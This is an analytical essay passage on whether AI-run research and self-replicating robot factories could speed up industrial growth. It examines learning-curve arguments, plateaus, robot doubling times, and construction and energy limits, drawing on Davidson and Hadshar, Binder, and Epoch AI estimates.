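One of the best-known results comes from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists who reviewed the data argued that it had made no new materials, and that the mistaken claim came largely from software misreading the measurements used to identify the products. The robots clearly worked fast, but the result doesn't give a value for m, because nobody ran a matching test with human chemists and because the dispute was over the checking, which the robots had not made more reliable.

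Clinical trials can be smaller if researchers can predict how each patient would fare without the treatment, since this removes some of the random variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter, and one of 0.7 cuts it by about half.

Halving the number of patients in a clinical trial shortens it by less than half, because each patient must still be followed for just as long. Suppose a trial takes a year to recruit its patients and then follows each of them for two years. With half the patients, recruitment takes six months and the whole trial takes two and a half years instead of three, which is 1.2 times as fast. The smaller trial is also more likely to miss rare harms. Cutting a trial from 3,000 patients to 1,500 raises the chance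 of missing a side effect that affects one person in 5,000 from 55% to 74%. If the trial missed it, doctors would have to find it after the drug went on sale.

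## Whether superhuman researchers would learn more from each unit made

Even if a technology can improve only through production, it could still improve quickly. Superhuman researchers might learn more from each unit, so a product would need less production to reach a given cost. AI might also run robots that build more robots and factories, which would add experience much faster than today's industry does. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explore this robot-driven growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. A reader soon raised the possibility of learning more from each unit.

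### One leap or a steeper curve

Davidson and Hadshar assumed that AI would move along the same experience curves as people. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that more intelligent researchers should need fewer doublings of production to halve a cost, because they learn faster and need fewer experiments.

One author replied that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit, but that this would be a one-time gain. If people needed to make 100 billion robots to reach a certain level of technology, a superintelligence would need to make 10 billion. After that, each doubling of the number made would save the same percentage as before.

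If a product has a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings of cumulative production cut its cost to about 11% of the starting level. If researchers learn ten times as much from each new unit, the effect is the same as about 3.3 more doublings, and the cost falls to about 5%. If the learning rate instead rises to 40%, the same ten doublings cut the cost to about 0.6%.

| Doublings of cumulative production | 20% learning rate | 20%, with ten times as much learnt per unit | 40% learning rate |
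|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 46% | 60% |
| 3 | 51% | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% | 0.6% |

The one-time gain is larger for the first two doublings, so early results from an AI-run factory might not show which kind of improvement it had achieved.

The difference greatly affects how long a speedup lasts. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, learning ten times as much per unit produces about ten years of ordinary cost decline. Most of that decline comes early, and the cost then goes back to falling by about 7% a year. With a learning rate of 40%, it would fall by about 15% a year for as long as the curve held.

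The author doubted the steeper curve because AI's advantage would have to keep growing. People on the 20% curve would need about 2.4 times as much cumulative production to match the 40% curve after one doubling, and about 7,600 times as much to match it after ten. The author saw no reason why a researcher who began by learning a few times as much from each unit should end up learning thousands of times as much.

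The reader answered that such ratios are normal when engineers get something right on the first attempt. Modern engineers can calculate how much rope a bridge needs to carry a hundred men, while an ancient culture might have learned this only after a thousand bridges failed. Food scientists can detect a poison in a new product and add a cooking step to remove it, a step that traditional cooks might have taken thousands of years to discover.

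These examples are plausible, although the thousand failed bridges are a guess. They show that a good theory can replace a lot of trial and error. But the theory came from earlier experience, since somebody first had to test ropes and identify poisons. Both questions can also be answered quickly. An engineer can measure in an afternoon how much weight a new rope bears, but finding out how it rots over ten wet winters takes much longer.

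The examples fit a one-time gain as well as a steeper learning curve. Engineers who get their first bridge right avoid the expensive early attempts, but that doesn't show how quickly their later bridges will get cheaper. The author conceded that the scientific method was a one-time leap of this kind and that superintelligence might make another, with an advantage over people of perhaps 10,000 to one. If that advantage built up gradually, it would look like a steeper curve.

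In the model by McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, cost falls as t^(−1/(γ·d)), where t is the number of attempts at improvement. If AI makes ten times as many useful attempts for each unit produced, t becomes ten times larger, but the slope of the learning curve stays the same. The slope changes only if components become easier to improve (a lower γ) or each change affects fewer of them (a lower d). With γ at 1, reducing d from three components to two raises the learning rate from 21% to 29%. Reaching 40% would require each change to affect only about 1.4 components on average, which seems hard in something like a car or a robot.

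Better engineers could even flatten the measured learning curve, as intensive planning before production did in the Boeing study. So a low learning rate in a factory designed by AI could be a sign of success.

### Plateaus

The reader also asked what would happen if ten-year-olds with rich parents tried to manufacture robots. The author thought they would get stuck long before matching Tesla, either unable to make a working robot at all or unable to make one at a reasonable price. If the children merely learnt a tenth as much from each unit, they would match Tesla after making ten times as many, which is hard to believe. By the same reasoning, people might get stuck at a point where superintelligence would not.

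If people stop learning from production and an AI system does not, the AI's advantage can grow without limit, even if both follow the same learning curve until then. Suppose people's costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but they learn nothing more after six doublings. Their cost stays at 26% of its starting level however much more they produce. An AI system that continued along the same curve would reach 11% after ten doublings.

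The author argued that curves flatten near the limits of the current technology, and that research into a new approach then starts another curve. This is close to Young's theory of bounded learning. The reader's example was firewood, whose price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, despite enormous growth in production, until people mechanised logging. Nobody has price records that old, but the explanation is reasonable because more practice with an axe would not have produced a chainsaw.

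The case for plateaus is stronger than the case for a permanently steeper curve, because it does not require AI to learn ever more from each unit. If there are plateaus, formal research also has the larger role, since AI would get past a plateau by inventing a new process.

Neither the reader nor the author had data on how learning rates vary with ability. The reader expected car companies to have different learning-curve slopes, while the author expected such differences to fade over a long enough period. Records from many companies making similar products could test this among human organisations, though the result might not apply to minds far more capable than humans.

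### Robots that build robot factories

The other way to speed up deployment is to make more units. In an industrial explosion, growth accelerates as automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after AI has automated most thinking work, because physical tasks are more varied and data on them is expensive to collect.

They describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, for example by watching their work through phone cameras and giving advice. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive, running firms three times as well and roughly doubling the number of manual workers. Robots then take over the physical work, including making robots. In the last stage, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

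One estimate of how fast robots could multiply at first comes from two calculations. In 2022 US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so if that capital were used only to make more capital, it would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, which pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction lengthens this to roughly a year.

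A year is the optimistic end of their estimates. Elsewhere in the essay they put the first doubling at "a few years", and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar then assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. They had no reliable experience curve for robots, so they collected figures from other sectors. The table adds the learning rate each figure implies.

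| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Implied learning rate | What has to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% | Production |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% | Production |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% | Production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% | Production |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | Production |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research |
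| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% | Research |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | Research |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes n doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of length T, the time needed for an endless series of doublings is

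total time = T / (1 − 2^(−1/n))

The expression in brackets is the learning rate, so the total time is the first doubling time divided by the learning rate. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (n) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2.0 years | 2 years |
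| 3 | 9.5 months | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years | about 5 years |
| 5 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | about 8 years |

Ten doublings multiply the stock of robots by about a thousand. Without any improvement in the robots, they would take ten years.

### Why the doublings could not go on for ever

Nobody can build a factory in 17 hours, and delays matter more as growth speeds up. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays, works out how fast an automated economy could copy itself. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives a simple equation for the effect of a delay in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If capital would grow at rate k with no delay, and new capital starts work only after a time L, the actual growth rate g satisfies

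g = k · e^(−g·L)

If capital could double every year without delays, a construction delay L of six months would lengthen the doubling time to nearly 16 months. If technology then made capital ten times cheaper to build, the doubling time would fall to 3.7 months, compared with 1.2 months without the delay. If capital became a hundred times cheaper, the doubling time would be 1.6 months, compared with less than four days without the delay. Further savings shorten the doubling time less and less unless construction also gets faster.

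Energy sets another limit, because a power system has to generate the energy needed to build the next one. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an automated economy running on electricity from today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build its power supply. Binder also considers a much lighter system designed to last one year instead of 25, and finds that even with decades of engineering advances it could not double faster than about once every ten days to a month.

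Research cannot remove these limits. The best plants already make iron and aluminium with only about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. If n is 3, the doubling time would reach ten days after about 16 doublings, when there might be about 6 billion robots. Growth could still be extremely fast then, but it would no longer be accelerating.

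### How good the inputs are

The experience curves are the weakest part of the calculation. The only figure for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that did not publish the raw data. The other figures come from sectors that may not resemble robotics, and the range for chemicals alone runs from one doubling to ten.

According to a footnote in *The Industrial Explosion*, three of the eight rows show how costs fell as cumulative research spending grew, not as production grew, and using them for robots assumes that research will double whenever the number of robots does. The difference is large for chips. By Irwin and Klenow's learning rate for memory chips, halving the cost takes about three doublings of production, compared with 0.2 doublings of research. The whole-economy figure, which Davidson and Hadshar use as a typical case, is also based on research, so it is weak evidence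 of what people would learn from making robots.

The production figures also rest on the assumption that the measured learning rate is entirely causal. If the wartime shares apply, a measured rate of 20% corresponds to a causal rate of about 9% to 14%, and an endless series of doublings would take 7 to 12 years instead of five. But other factors would still make robots cheaper, and AI might speed up some of them.

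Newer prices can't show how the cost of one kind of robot falls with experience, because they are for different machines from different makers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for around $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, note that Chinese firms sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does.

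The price of robots may not matter much anyway. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, Binder finds that in an economy designed to copy itself as fast as possible, robot manufacturing would make up 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Making all robots and AI computing free would raise the growth rate by less than a tenth. The experience curves for buildings, machine tools and power plants therefore matter most, and some of these have been disappointing, including the one for coal plants.

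Products can also become cheaper without machines being able to copy them faster. Binder estimates that the rate at which the US economy could have copied itself, if labour had been free, more than halved between 1947 and 2017. Manufacturers had mostly used new technology to replace workers with more machines, which lowered costs when workers were expensive but increased the capital needed for each unit of output. Historical experience curves include these savings on labour, which would be worth little once robots did the work.

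AI researchers would have good reason to save capital. Binder estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months if manufacturers chose older methods that need less machinery, used cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long, and left out offices and driver's cabs. He is unsure about several of these changes, but none of them requires new science.

### The first doubling

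Any error in the first doubling time changes the whole forecast in proportion. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, the endless series of doublings would take about 6, 15 or 23 years for n = 1, 3 or 5.

Binder's tables give some support for a doubling time of about a year. With factories working around the clock, costlier mining and energy, and realistic construction delays, he finds 1.2 years, or 2.2 years if people consume a plausible share of the output. He assumes that AI can do all work and that technology does not otherwise improve, so this growth does not depend on learning by doing.

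However, that figure describes an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. Binder expects the change from today's economy to take several years, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. One reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could plausibly be the bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and has long lead times. Binder was sceptical, since chips make up a small share of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail.

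The doubling time also depends on how much people consume. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation assumes that robots and factories produce only more robots and factories. One of them pointed out in the comments that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that at this rate the doublings would take five times as long. People would probably reinvest more once robots can run factories, because extra factories are now of little use without workers. Binder thinks competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, and calculates that reinvesting half would give a doubling time of 20 months.

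Denain and Rivière approach the question by looking at today's factories. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though it can take as little as six to nine, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

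If demand for capable robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027, they think the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Production would have to double every 9 to 12 months from the 200,000 a year they project for 2027. They assume human engineers and workers throughout, so an industry run by AI might grow faster. But a small industry can double much more easily than the whole physical economy, and the growth they project relies on steel, power and machines that other industries already supply.

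Even a sceptical forecast can imply a fairly short doubling time. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If the count starts at about 100,000, that means 10 to 13 doublings of nine months to two years each. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether later doublings would get shorter. The rest is about when a robot able to do most human work will exist, which cannot be estimated from experience curves.

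### Experience that takes time

Faster production would give researchers much more to learn from. Ten doublings of cumulative production take about 31 years if it grows by 25% a year and ten years if it doubles every year. With the acceleration Davidson and Hadshar expect, they might take between two and six years.

But when growth is fast, few machines are old. If the stock doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old and only about 3% is more than five years old. If it doubles every month, fewer than one machine in 4,000 has run for a year. Researchers would have plenty of evidence about faults that appear early and little about slow wear.

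For many machines this might not matter much. Equipment in a fast-growing economy only has to work long enough to help build its replacements, which is why Binder considers solar panels that last a single year. Engineers could accept machines that wear out quickly and improve the next version, except for products like airliners and hip implants, which have to be safe for many years.
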